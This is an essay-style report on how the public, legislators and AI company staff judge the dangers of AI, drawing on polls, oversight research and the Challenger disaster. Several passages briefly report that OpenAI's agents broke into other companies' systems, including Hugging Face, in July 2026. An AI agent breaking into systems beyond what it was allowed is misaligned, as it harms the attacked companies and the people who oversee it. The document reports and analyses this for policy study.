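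However, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development, and writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but complains that Amodei asserts the claim about small risks without arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length.

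The small effect points to a problem that a fire alarm would not solve. Someone who leaves a burning building alone is safe, but a company that stops developing AI alone falls behind its competitors and is still exposed to whatever they build. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" said they went to the government because no company could slow down by itself under "intense competitive pressure". They had already overcome any embarrassment about saying that AI was dangerous, but they had no assurance that other companies would slow down too.

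In 2017, Yudkowsky mainly wanted researchers to start working on safety, which anyone can do without waiting for a rival. Social permission may be all people need to start, and by late 2026 they largely had it. Slowing the whole industry also requires an agreement that the companies can check and enforce.

### Which predictions have held

| Prediction | Author | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
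| No sign before AGI will make everyone agree that it is near and what to do | Yudkowsky | Held so far, even after the Riemann proof and the break-ins |
| Heads of major AI groups will go on dismissing the danger | Yudkowsky | Mostly failed; those at OpenAI and Anthropic now call for slower development |
| People will say that the danger distracts from more respectable problems | Yudkowsky | Held, though some of those saying it are critics of the companies |
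| Any general panic will come from something like a Hollywood film and concern trivial dangers | Yudkowsky | Failed; September's alarm followed real incidents and concerned extinction |
| Institutions that ignored the danger will not respond well to a shock | Yudkowsky | Mixed; companies paused and added safeguards, but briefly and without a common rule |
| Concern will build in steps, without a single trigger | Grace | Held, though the July incidents made one step much larger |
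| Respected people's warnings will make concern more acceptable than new capabilities do | Grace | Held in 2023 and again in September 2026 |
| Worry will become a side that people join, with pressure in both directions | Grace | Partly held; Sharp's listener is one example |

Grace's account better describes how concern spread. Each public warning made the next one easier, and by the time a researcher resigned in September 2026, many others, including his chief executive, had already voiced concern. Yudkowsky was more accurate about the lack of agreement on what to do. Well-informed observers still argued about the meaning of events that would have astonished most people in 2017.

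His claim about timing is harder to judge because we don't know when AGI will arrive. He thought it might become acceptable to call AGI close, but only when the signs were blatant and very little time was left. People now say openly that it is close, which is about as late as he feared if AGI arrives in 2027, but a generation ahead if it arrives in 2045.

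## How worried is the public about AI, and does the worry show?

In late September 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic, the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly".

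That month's alarm may have had little to do with the result. In February, 63% of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Excluding the 16% who were unsure, the figure was 75%. The two polls are too different to show that this share fell, but they give no sign that it rose.

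The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults in February and March how AI would affect the United States over the next ten years. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 17% expected a positive impact and 42% a negative one, while 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center interviewed mostly the same people again in June and July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the three figures at 18%, 39% and 68%, changes small enough to be due to chance. However, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The second round of interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies.

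The longest trend comes from a question Pew has asked since 2021, about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the "more concerned" share jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since, although AI has become far more capable.

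Answers to other poll questions have changed recently. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten Americans told Gallup and Bentley University in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from the third week of September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

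Wording affects all these figures. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, which leaves few on the positive side. But more people were negative than positive in all five surveys.

### From agreement to action

Someone can agree that AI is risky without worrying about it in daily life, ranking it among the country's main problems, or doing anything about it that others can see. The share of people falls steeply from the first of these to the last, though commentators often treat them as the same thing.

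*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll from September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in all seven countries surveyed preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation.

Daily worry is less common. The think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. About half of them rated several statements on a scale from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). A statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2. People often agree with whatever a survey puts to them, but these participants gave a statement in favour of speeding AI up an average of −0.3. Yet when the researchers asked how much people worried about AI's impact on their lives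 and on society, 37% answered "only a little bit" and 19% "not at all", leaving about 44% who worried at least a fair amount.

Rethink Priorities' surveys suggest that worry about AI rose after April 2023 but changed little between the summer of 2024 and early 2025. An adult picked at random in early 2025 had about a 59% chance of being more worried than one picked in April 2023, and a 51% chance of being more worried than one picked in the summer of 2024, where 50% would mean no change. The researchers suggested that worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, though they expected a major event to change that. The surveys were done before the incidents of 2026.

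Many people seem to expect the harm to fall on somebody else. In 2026, 79% of Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Annenberg asked about a milder harm, losing a job or some hours because of AI, and 41% of employed people were worried. *What concerns people about AI?* (Travis M.) reports the same pattern among 403 people recruited online in October 2025: 43% were more concerned about society than about their own lives, and 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. This gap need not reflect wishful thinking, because if AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs, the 79% would be right and so would most of the workers who expected to keep theirs.

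Very few people bring up AI unprompted. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, people name the country's biggest problems in their own words. In September 2026, 1% gave an answer that Gallup filed under the advancement of computers and technology, the nearest category to AI, while 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living. Gallup may have filed some fears about AI under other headings, such as unemployment, but only 1% named that. The poll is dated 1 September, a week before Coxon's post, so it may have missed some of that month's alarm.

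Far more people express concern about AI when a pollster brings it up. In a Fox News poll in May, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The difference doesn't mean those voters were insincere. In Gallup's September poll, the environment, pollution and climate change together also came to 1%, although about two thirds of Americans worry about climate change. People can put only a few problems at the top of their list, so a low rank is little evidence of whether they are worried.

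The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, found that AI was a low priority for people in other countries too. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025).

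Visible action is harder to measure. When New York's city council held a hearing on AI safety on 5 October 2026, a news photographer photographed "a small group" with signs outside City Hall. The picture accompanied *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a report on the AP-NORC poll.

| Measure | Finding | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
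| Agreeing that AI is risky | 73% concerned about a threat to human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 |
| Worrying in daily life | 44% worry at least a fair amount | Rethink Priorities | February–April 2025 |
| Naming it as a top problem | 1% name computers or technology | Gallup | September 2026 |
| Doing something visible | A small demonstration; no percentage | Ortutay and Sanders | October 2026 |

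Because these questions went to different people at different times, the size of each drop is only approximate.

Data centres are an exception to the quiet. Ortutay and Sanders write that data centres featured prominently in major political races that autumn. Each one has a specific location, and often a planning hearing where neighbours can object. But people also oppose data centres because of noise and electricity bills, so turnout at these hearings is a poor measure of how many people fear AI itself.

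People see one another's use of AI more than their opinions of it. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), roughly one in four adults use chatbots daily, while more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. An office worker who sees her colleagues using a chatbot all day may conclude that they are happy with it. In Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users were more positive than other people, but equal shares of them (29%) expected AI to have a negative and a positive impact on the country, and 63% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. The share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between Annenberg's two surveys, but observers can't tell from this behavior whether someone avoids AI on principle or just has no use for it.

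### What headlines about catastrophe change

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as Lennard and other critics argue. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried more about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about humanity's survival.

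The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not reduce people's other worries. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where coverage or debate about extinction may take up space or time that would have gone to problems such as biased hiring software.

Surveys also suggest that people who worry about ethical problems with AI, such as bias, tend to worry about more speculative dangers too. Rethink Priorities showed some participants a statement that put the ethical problems ahead of the speculative dangers, and those who agreed with it were more likely to agree that AI poses significant danger. When the researchers removed the comparison and left only the ethical concerns, average agreement with the statement rose from 1.0 to 1.4. Travis M. asked about 16 concerns, from scams to superintelligence, and found that people who scored high on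 any one tended to score high on all the others. Much of what pollsters record as fear of a particular danger may therefore be general unease about AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger with no precedent in their own lives, but their test does not show whether these are the reasons. Another possible reason is that many people think extinction unlikely, as other surveys they cite have found.

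### What people think others think

No published survey seems to have asked people how worried they think others are about AI. The claim that Americans underestimate one another's worry about it is therefore an inference from other subjects, mainly climate change. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* found that people in 11 countries underestimated how many others shared their belief that humans are causing climate change.

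The inference is reasonable but could easily be wrong. Colleagues' everyday use of AI makes them look calmer than they are, which would lead people to underestimate how worried others are. But by September 2026 the fear of AI was all over the news, and someone who judged her neighbours by the headlines might overestimate their worry.

Americans may underestimate how many others think AI is developing too fast and overestimate how many worry about it in daily life, because people's guesses about percentages tend towards the middle. If people guessed about AI as they do about marriage or schooling, they would put the 64% who think it is developing too fast at about 58%. If they were as pessimistic about others' views as they are on climate, they would guess around 40%. But only about 44% of Americans worry about AI at least a fair amount in daily life, so the tendency towards the middle would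 raise guesses of that figure.

### Hidden worry or shallow worry

Most Americans say AI is risky, but few do anything about it that a neighbour could see. One explanation is that they are hiding serious concern. Another is that their concern is real but shallow, and they seldom think about it unless a pollster asks.

People hiding their worry does not easily explain why so few say they worry about AI in daily life. Someone afraid of looking foolish may avoid the subject at dinner, but she has much less reason to play down her worry to a researcher by saying she worries "only a little bit". Internet searches are also private, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Embarrassment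 in front of others would not stop people from searching, though they may use other search terms or avoid a frightening subject even when alone.

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) gives more direct evidence that the public's worry is shallow. A majority of Americans were concerned about AI's long-term impact on society, but only half had thought about it with any frequency.

Shallow concern therefore seems the better explanation for most people, but it fits the most worried less well. In Rethink Priorities' survey, about 15% chose an answer stronger than "a fair amount". In a railway carriage of thirty typical Americans, four or five would be this worried, and about thirteen would worry at least a fair amount. The most worried could be keeping quiet because they misjudge how worried the other passengers are. They may also see nothing useful to do, since 39% of adults told AP-NORC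 that neither political party could be trusted to do a good job on AI.

Silence can also weaken the worry itself, much as the men at Princeton grew more comfortable with campus drinking. Someone who was alarmed about AI in 2023 but never heard a friend mention it may have stopped worrying by 2025. If she told a pollster she wasn't worried, she would be answering honestly, even though other people's silence had changed her mind.

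### How to tell them apart

Pollsters could test whether people hide their worry about AI by varying how private their answers are. AP-NORC surveys some people online and others by telephone. If a pollster randomly assigned people to one or the other, and those who spoke to an interviewer reported less worry, embarrassment would be a likely reason.

A list experiment gives even more privacy. Researchers show half of the participants a list of four common worries and ask how many they have, but not which ones. The other half see the same list with AI added. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 2.1, about 60% of people are worried about AI, although no participant has had to admit it. If only 44% say so when asked directly, about 16% of people are hiding their worry.

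To test whether mistaken beliefs about others' worry keep people quiet, researchers could ask participants to guess how many Americans are worried about AI, tell a random half the true figure, and then invite everyone to write to a legislator under their own name. If people had stayed quiet because they thought few others were worried, those who learned the figure should write more often. If their concern was shallow, few in either half would write. Researchers could also let participants anonymously donate part of their survey payment to AI safety work, since people who hide their worry could do so safely, while those who are barely worried would have little reason to.

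A survey that follows the same people through an outcry could show whether their private views changed or only what they said in public. Annenberg already has the "before" half of such a survey, because it interviewed 1,241 people twice before the break-ins of July 2026 became known. If it interviewed them again and found that many more now talked about AI but their expectations about it had hardly changed since the spring, the September alarm would look more like old concern being voiced than like new fear.

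## How do legislators and regulators decide that a danger is real?

Legislators cannot examine everything they are responsible for, so they have to choose between searching for problems and waiting to hear about them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called the first approach "police patrol" oversight and the second "fire alarm" oversight. In police patrol oversight, a committee picks part of an agency's work and examines it on its own initiative. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups find out what an agency is doing, object to it and seek a remedy. A law might require an agency to publish its plans and hold a hearing, so that people who would be harmed learn of the plans in time to object. Yudkowsky uses "fire alarm" for a signal from which everyone learns that it is acceptable to act, but here the term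 covers any complaint that reaches an official.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer "fire alarms", which rely on other people's complaints, to "patrols", in which committees look for problems themselves. A patrol takes up legislators' time with activities that may be harming nobody they represent. With a fire alarm, the people who complain do most of the searching at their own expense, and the legislator gets credit for solving their problem. Many scholars had previously taken the rarity of patrols as a sign that Congress neglected oversight. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed, so it does not just wait for complaints.

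Agencies often know more than the legislators who supervise them. According to Lupia and McCubbins's *Learning from Oversight* (1994), some scholars conclude that bureaucrats will use this advantage to mislead Congress, while others assume that oversight prevents it. Officials have the same problem with AI companies, which know far more about their own models than any legislator does.

### When nobody complains

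Officials who wait for a complaint, or "fire alarm", will treat a hazard as safe unless somebody notices the harm, knows who caused it and thinks it worth complaining about. A farmer who loses a million dollars to a factory's fumes will call his representative, but if the fumes cost a million people a dollar each, probably nobody will. A family breathing radon doesn't know it has anything to complain about, and a worker who will fall ill in twenty years has not been harmed yet.

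Suppose 20 of a region's 200 factories are leaking a toxic gas. If the gas stinks, neighbours might report 18 of the leaks. If it has no smell and takes years to make anyone ill, they will report none. An inspector who takes a gas detector to 20 factories chosen at random will find two leaks on average, whether or not the gas smells.

The inspector finds far fewer leaks than the neighbours do when the gas stinks, but she can estimate from her results roughly how many she has missed. Two leaks in 20 factories suggest that about a tenth of all the factories are leaking. Finding no leaks is also informative, because if 20 factories in the region were leaking, she would miss all of them only about 11% of the time. Her finding nothing therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11, comparing 20 leaks with none. When neighbours cannot smell the gas, the ratio for their silence is 1, which means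 it is no evidence either way.

Patrols also work only if the inspector knows which hazard to look for and someone acts on what she finds. Lucy Deane was on patrol as an inspector when she reported the danger of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain had no rules on the dust until 1931.

Fire-alarm oversight also depends on people outside government paying attention. Seifter (2018) finds that American state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and the shrinking state press follow them less closely. This matters for AI because the states have written much of America's AI law while Congress has failed to agree on any. An absence of complaints about how a state agency handles AI may therefore mean that nobody is monitoring it.

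### How well officials read the public

Legislators also use complaints to judge what voters think. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 state politicians about their constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Republicans overestimated it more than Democrats did, even in the same district, so differences between districts don't explain the gap.

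Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians misjudge public opinion because of who contacts them, since Republican citizens had been especially likely to get in touch, particularly with Republican legislators. If, for example, 40% of a district holds some view and those people write twice as often as everyone else, they send 57% of the letters, and a legislator who judges opinion by her mail will wrongly conclude that most of the district holds that view.

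Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, found that senior congressional aides also misjudged what constituents wanted. Aides who relied most on conservative and business groups for policy information misjudged them the most. Aides tended to assume that constituents agreed with them, the same egocentric bias that Mildenberger found in beliefs about climate opinion.

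In Norway, researchers asked 1,739 citizens, 794 local politicians and 1,192 civil servants about a weekly meat-free day in canteens to cut emissions. Some people in each group gave their own opinion, and the rest said whether they thought most Norwegians agreed with the idea. Although 52% of citizens supported it, 61% of citizens, 74% of politicians and 55% of civil servants thought most people were against it. Politicians supported the idea less than citizens did, and civil servants supported it more, so the tendency to assume that others share one's own views (egocentric bias) may explain part of the pattern.

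The civil servants came closest to the truth, but they did worse than citizens with similar backgrounds and politics. Their job did not seem to give them a better sense of public opinion. The errors may be small, however, because actual support was 52%, and an official who would have guessed 48% counts as wrong. The researchers also asked about only one policy.

Officials could overestimate or underestimate public concern about AI, because the people who contact them about it are unlikely to be typical. AI companies, safety campaigners and people living near proposed data centres all have strong reasons to contact them. A legislator whose constituents write mainly about a data centre may overestimate how many are angry about it and underestimate how many fear AI itself.

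### What officials say about AI

Many officials wanted to regulate AI before most voters had used it. In December 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers invited all 7,355 American state legislators to take a survey. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) report that 65% of the 129 who replied thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Legislators who already cared about AI were probably more likely to reply, so the share among all legislators may have been lower.

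Agreement was weaker on specific rules. Only 45% would have supported a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. The researchers also asked legislators whom they would listen to about AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but on ethical and social questions both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups.

Two Colorado bills hint that testimony from academics can influence legislators. In 2021, insurers and business groups testified against a bill on AI in insurance pricing, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and no academics appeared. The bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, academics were the largest group of witnesses on a bill restricting facial recognition, and that bill won more Republican support. But the bills dealt with different subjects, and insurers had more to lose from the first.

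*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and about 500 in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
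| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

These changes are too large to be due to chance, and no disaster had occurred that could have prompted them. Officials had seen what the new systems could do and had also seen other people become alarmed about them. The surveys cannot separate the effects of these two influences.

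Of the local officials, 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. Most (57%) thought it unlikely that they would have to make such decisions in the next few years. They may have been right, but if officials at every level of government expect another level to deal with AI, diffusion of responsibility could leave nobody looking for problems.

### What moved officials in 2026

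The July break-ins by OpenAI's agents gave officials something specific to investigate. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a letter in which Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, asked OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face. Hawley sent the letter in September, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack but within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so the public alarm may have determined when he sent it.

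The resignation itself seems to have moved other senators. People familiar with the negotiations told Semafor that it was the main reason a bipartisan group of three senators was drafting an AI safety bill. Coxon offered little evidence that experts didn't already have, but he made insiders' fears much more visible. The anonymous sources may have given him too much credit, since OpenAI was also lobbying Congress for safety requirements that week. California's governor signed two AI safety bills the day after Coxon's post, but the legislature had passed them before he posted.

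The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, was responding mainly to incidents. It began its investigation in the summer, before the September alarm, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) broke the news of the subpoenas in October in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

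The investigation combines both kinds of oversight, because alarms prompted it and the agency is now searching the companies' records itself. But much of the alarm came from the companies' own disclosures. If OpenAI had kept quiet about the break-ins, the FTC would have had to rely on the attacked companies to report them, and it might never have learned of a dangerous test result that harmed no outsider. The FTC's powers also shape what it looks for. It can ask whether a company misled its customers about safety, which is a different question from whether a future model could cause a catastrophe.

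Officials find it easier to act when there are identifiable victims. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Parents can see a change in a child and complain, so fire alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, can detect this danger.

Widespread concern does not always convince officials that a danger is real, as President Trump's response to AI shows. In mid-September, the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and new federal laws, and polls showed that most Americans were worried. Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). Later that month, he had executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation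 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). But by mid-October, a government task force had commissioned a report on AI's risks and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents.

### What the midterms told legislators

The November midterm elections gave legislators a new reason to take AI seriously, but no new evidence of how dangerous it is. The Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. It expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas about how companies test and monitor their models. WilmerHale sells advice on handling such investigations, so it has an interest in making them sound likely, but Democratic leaders have publicly promised several.

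Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cite a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. The Democrats' House campaign committee still mentioned AI or data centres in its messaging for almost half of the key battleground races, and one advertisement in Montana featured the AI researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction.

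The campaigns may still have read voters correctly. Guns and abortion have never been top-five issues for most Americans, but the few people who vote on them can decide a close race. AI is also tied to issues that more voters care about, such as electricity bills. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks that AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

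Voters passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centres. These votes are better evidence of what the public wants than the congressional results, because each was on one specific question. But, like turnout at planning hearings, they don't show how many voters were afraid of AI itself.

Hashim expects strong AI legislation partly because legislators now have less to fear from the industry. Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million from technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder, set out to discourage regulation. It lost the only competitive race it entered, while groups that favour AI safety did well. A legislator who privately worried about AI may have kept quiet because she expected a lot of hostile advertising if she spoke up. In Granovetter's terms, the election lowered her threshold for speaking up without making her more worried. But if Hashim is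 right that AI decided few votes, legislators may be inferring too much from the results.

### The United Nations and expert advice

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who does not answer to voters, called at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November for countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

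The next day he told the Security Council that the UN's new scientific panel on AI gives every country the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Of the officials who acted in 2026, he relied most openly on expert advice, although he also pointed to the use of AI in current wars. Shared evidence could help governments that have no AI experts of their own, but if they all depend on one panel, they will also share its mistakes. He cannot make any country follow the framework, and the summit's declaration dealt largely with helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

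Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said people trust because governments hold the makers to account. Those industries got many of their rules after people were hurt or badly frightened, as nuclear power did after Three Mile Island. Officials could also learn from reports of near misses.

### The case for waiting for visible harm

Officials who wait until a technology has visibly hurt someone are less likely to regulate the wrong thing. State legislators who discussed AI between 2019 and 2022 were concerned with matters such as hiring software and insurance pricing. A strict law passed then would probably have done little about AI agents that break into other companies' systems. Precautions can also hurt people, as the 1976 swine flu vaccinations did, and a rule that delays a useful technology harms people who will never know what they missed. Officials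 who feel poorly informed, as most of those surveyed by Hatz and colleagues did, have particular reason to be cautious about regulating.

Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 debate in Idaho over a bill that required proof that software for deciding which defendants to release before trial was free of bias. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers, called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". He objected that the existing bail system was unfair to poor defendants, and that the bill would delay reform because of "a theoretical potential problem" with algorithms.

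Waiting is safe only when the first visible harm is small and officials can still limit what follows. With asbestos they could not, because by the time people were dying, the dust had already reached everyone who would die over the next few decades. Waiting is also unsafe if the technology has become too widespread to change, as in the Collingridge dilemma, or if the first harm is a catastrophe.

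Suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Precautions would cost 3 units and prevent the harm completely, while waiting for the harm to appear would cost 20 units if the danger is real. Waiting then costs 2 units on average (10% of 20), which is less than the cost of taking precautions at once.

But officials could also look for the danger first. Suppose an inspection costs 0.2 units, detects 80% of real dangers and never raises a false alarm. Officials pay for precautions only if it finds something, and suffer the harm only if it misses a real danger. The average cost is

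0.2 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20) = 0.84 units.

Inspecting first costs less than half as much as waiting, even though the inspection misses one danger in five. The case for waiting therefore gives regulators little reason not to inspect, though it is a good argument against expensive rules.

The two sides disagree most about catastrophes. If waiting could lead to a loss of 2,000 units instead of 20, the average loss from waiting rises to 200, and immediate precautions become the best choice because even a good inspection would miss the danger too often. Someone who favours waiting can object that a campaigner could justify almost any rule this way by imagining a large enough disaster. The result depends on the 10% probability, and officials have no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate it from.

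Idaho's legislators eventually dropped the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased and instead opened its documents to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The bill's sponsor said, "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The revised bill passed unanimously. Legislators who doubted that there was a problem could support it alongside those who were sure of one, and it gave outsiders a better chance of finding out who was right.

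One of California's new laws does something similar for the most capable AI models. It requires the state to designate independent organisations to assess the models' risks, but gives it until January 2028 to do so. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that some people expect AI to be able to train more powerful successors without human help as early as the summer of 2027.

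## How do AI researchers and company staff judge danger from one another?

Staff at AI companies can examine unreleased models, unlike voters and legislators, but nobody examines everything. An engineer who speeds up a model's training may know little about how it behaves in safety tests, so she judges much of the danger by how worried her colleagues seem. How worried they seem depends partly on what they risk by voicing concern at work.

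In 2000, the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed an explanation for organisational silence, their term for when many employees know about a problem but few tell their bosses. In their account, the silence starts with managers who dislike criticism and believe that they know best, that employees mainly look after themselves and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers make decisions at the top, rarely ask for feedback and react badly when they get it. Employees discuss this among themselves and come to believe that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. A new recruit can pick up this belief from colleagues without ever raising a concern.

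With Patricia Hewlin, they later interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and the media. Of these, 85% recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, most often because they feared being seen as negative. The figure doesn't show how often people keep quiet, since a single occasion was enough to be counted.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

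Employees can also stop seeing a problem as a problem. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had known for years that gas was damaging these rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had gradually come to treat the damage as normal, a process she called the normalization of deviance. In her view, managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

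Vaughan found that the same steps were repeated over several years. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, such as a scorched ring, and officially recorded that the risk had increased. They ran tests and calculations, which showed a margin of safety, so they formally accepted the damage and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the flight became part of the case for accepting the next piece of damage.

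The designers had expected no damage to the rings. After gas ate into one on the second flight, in 1981, engineers tested rings with almost twice as much damage and found they still sealed. By 1985 gas was getting past the first ring, and engineers reasoned that the second would hold. Each decision was a small step from the one before, but together they departed far from the original design.

The safe flights were much weaker evidence than they seemed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, after 24 safe ones. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% (0.99²⁴) if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 0.79, so the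 safe flights were only weak evidence for the managers' figure.

One criticism of Vaughan's account is that some engineers never accepted the damage. Six months before the accident, Roger Boisjoly of Morton Thiokol warned in a memo that a failed joint could kill the crew. On the eve of the launch, he and a colleague argued against flying in the cold. On this view, managers overruled people who saw the danger clearly, and blaming a shared culture excuses those managers too easily. Vaughan answers that the engineers had supported earlier flights despite known damage and had only weak data on the effects of cold. Her theory explains the years before the launch better than the decision made the night before it.

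That night also shows how silence can mislead colleagues. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed the launch by telephone. Morton Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and the two engineers repeated their case where NASA could not hear them. When the call resumed, the company's managers recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. People at the other sites could easily have concluded that the engineers had changed their minds.

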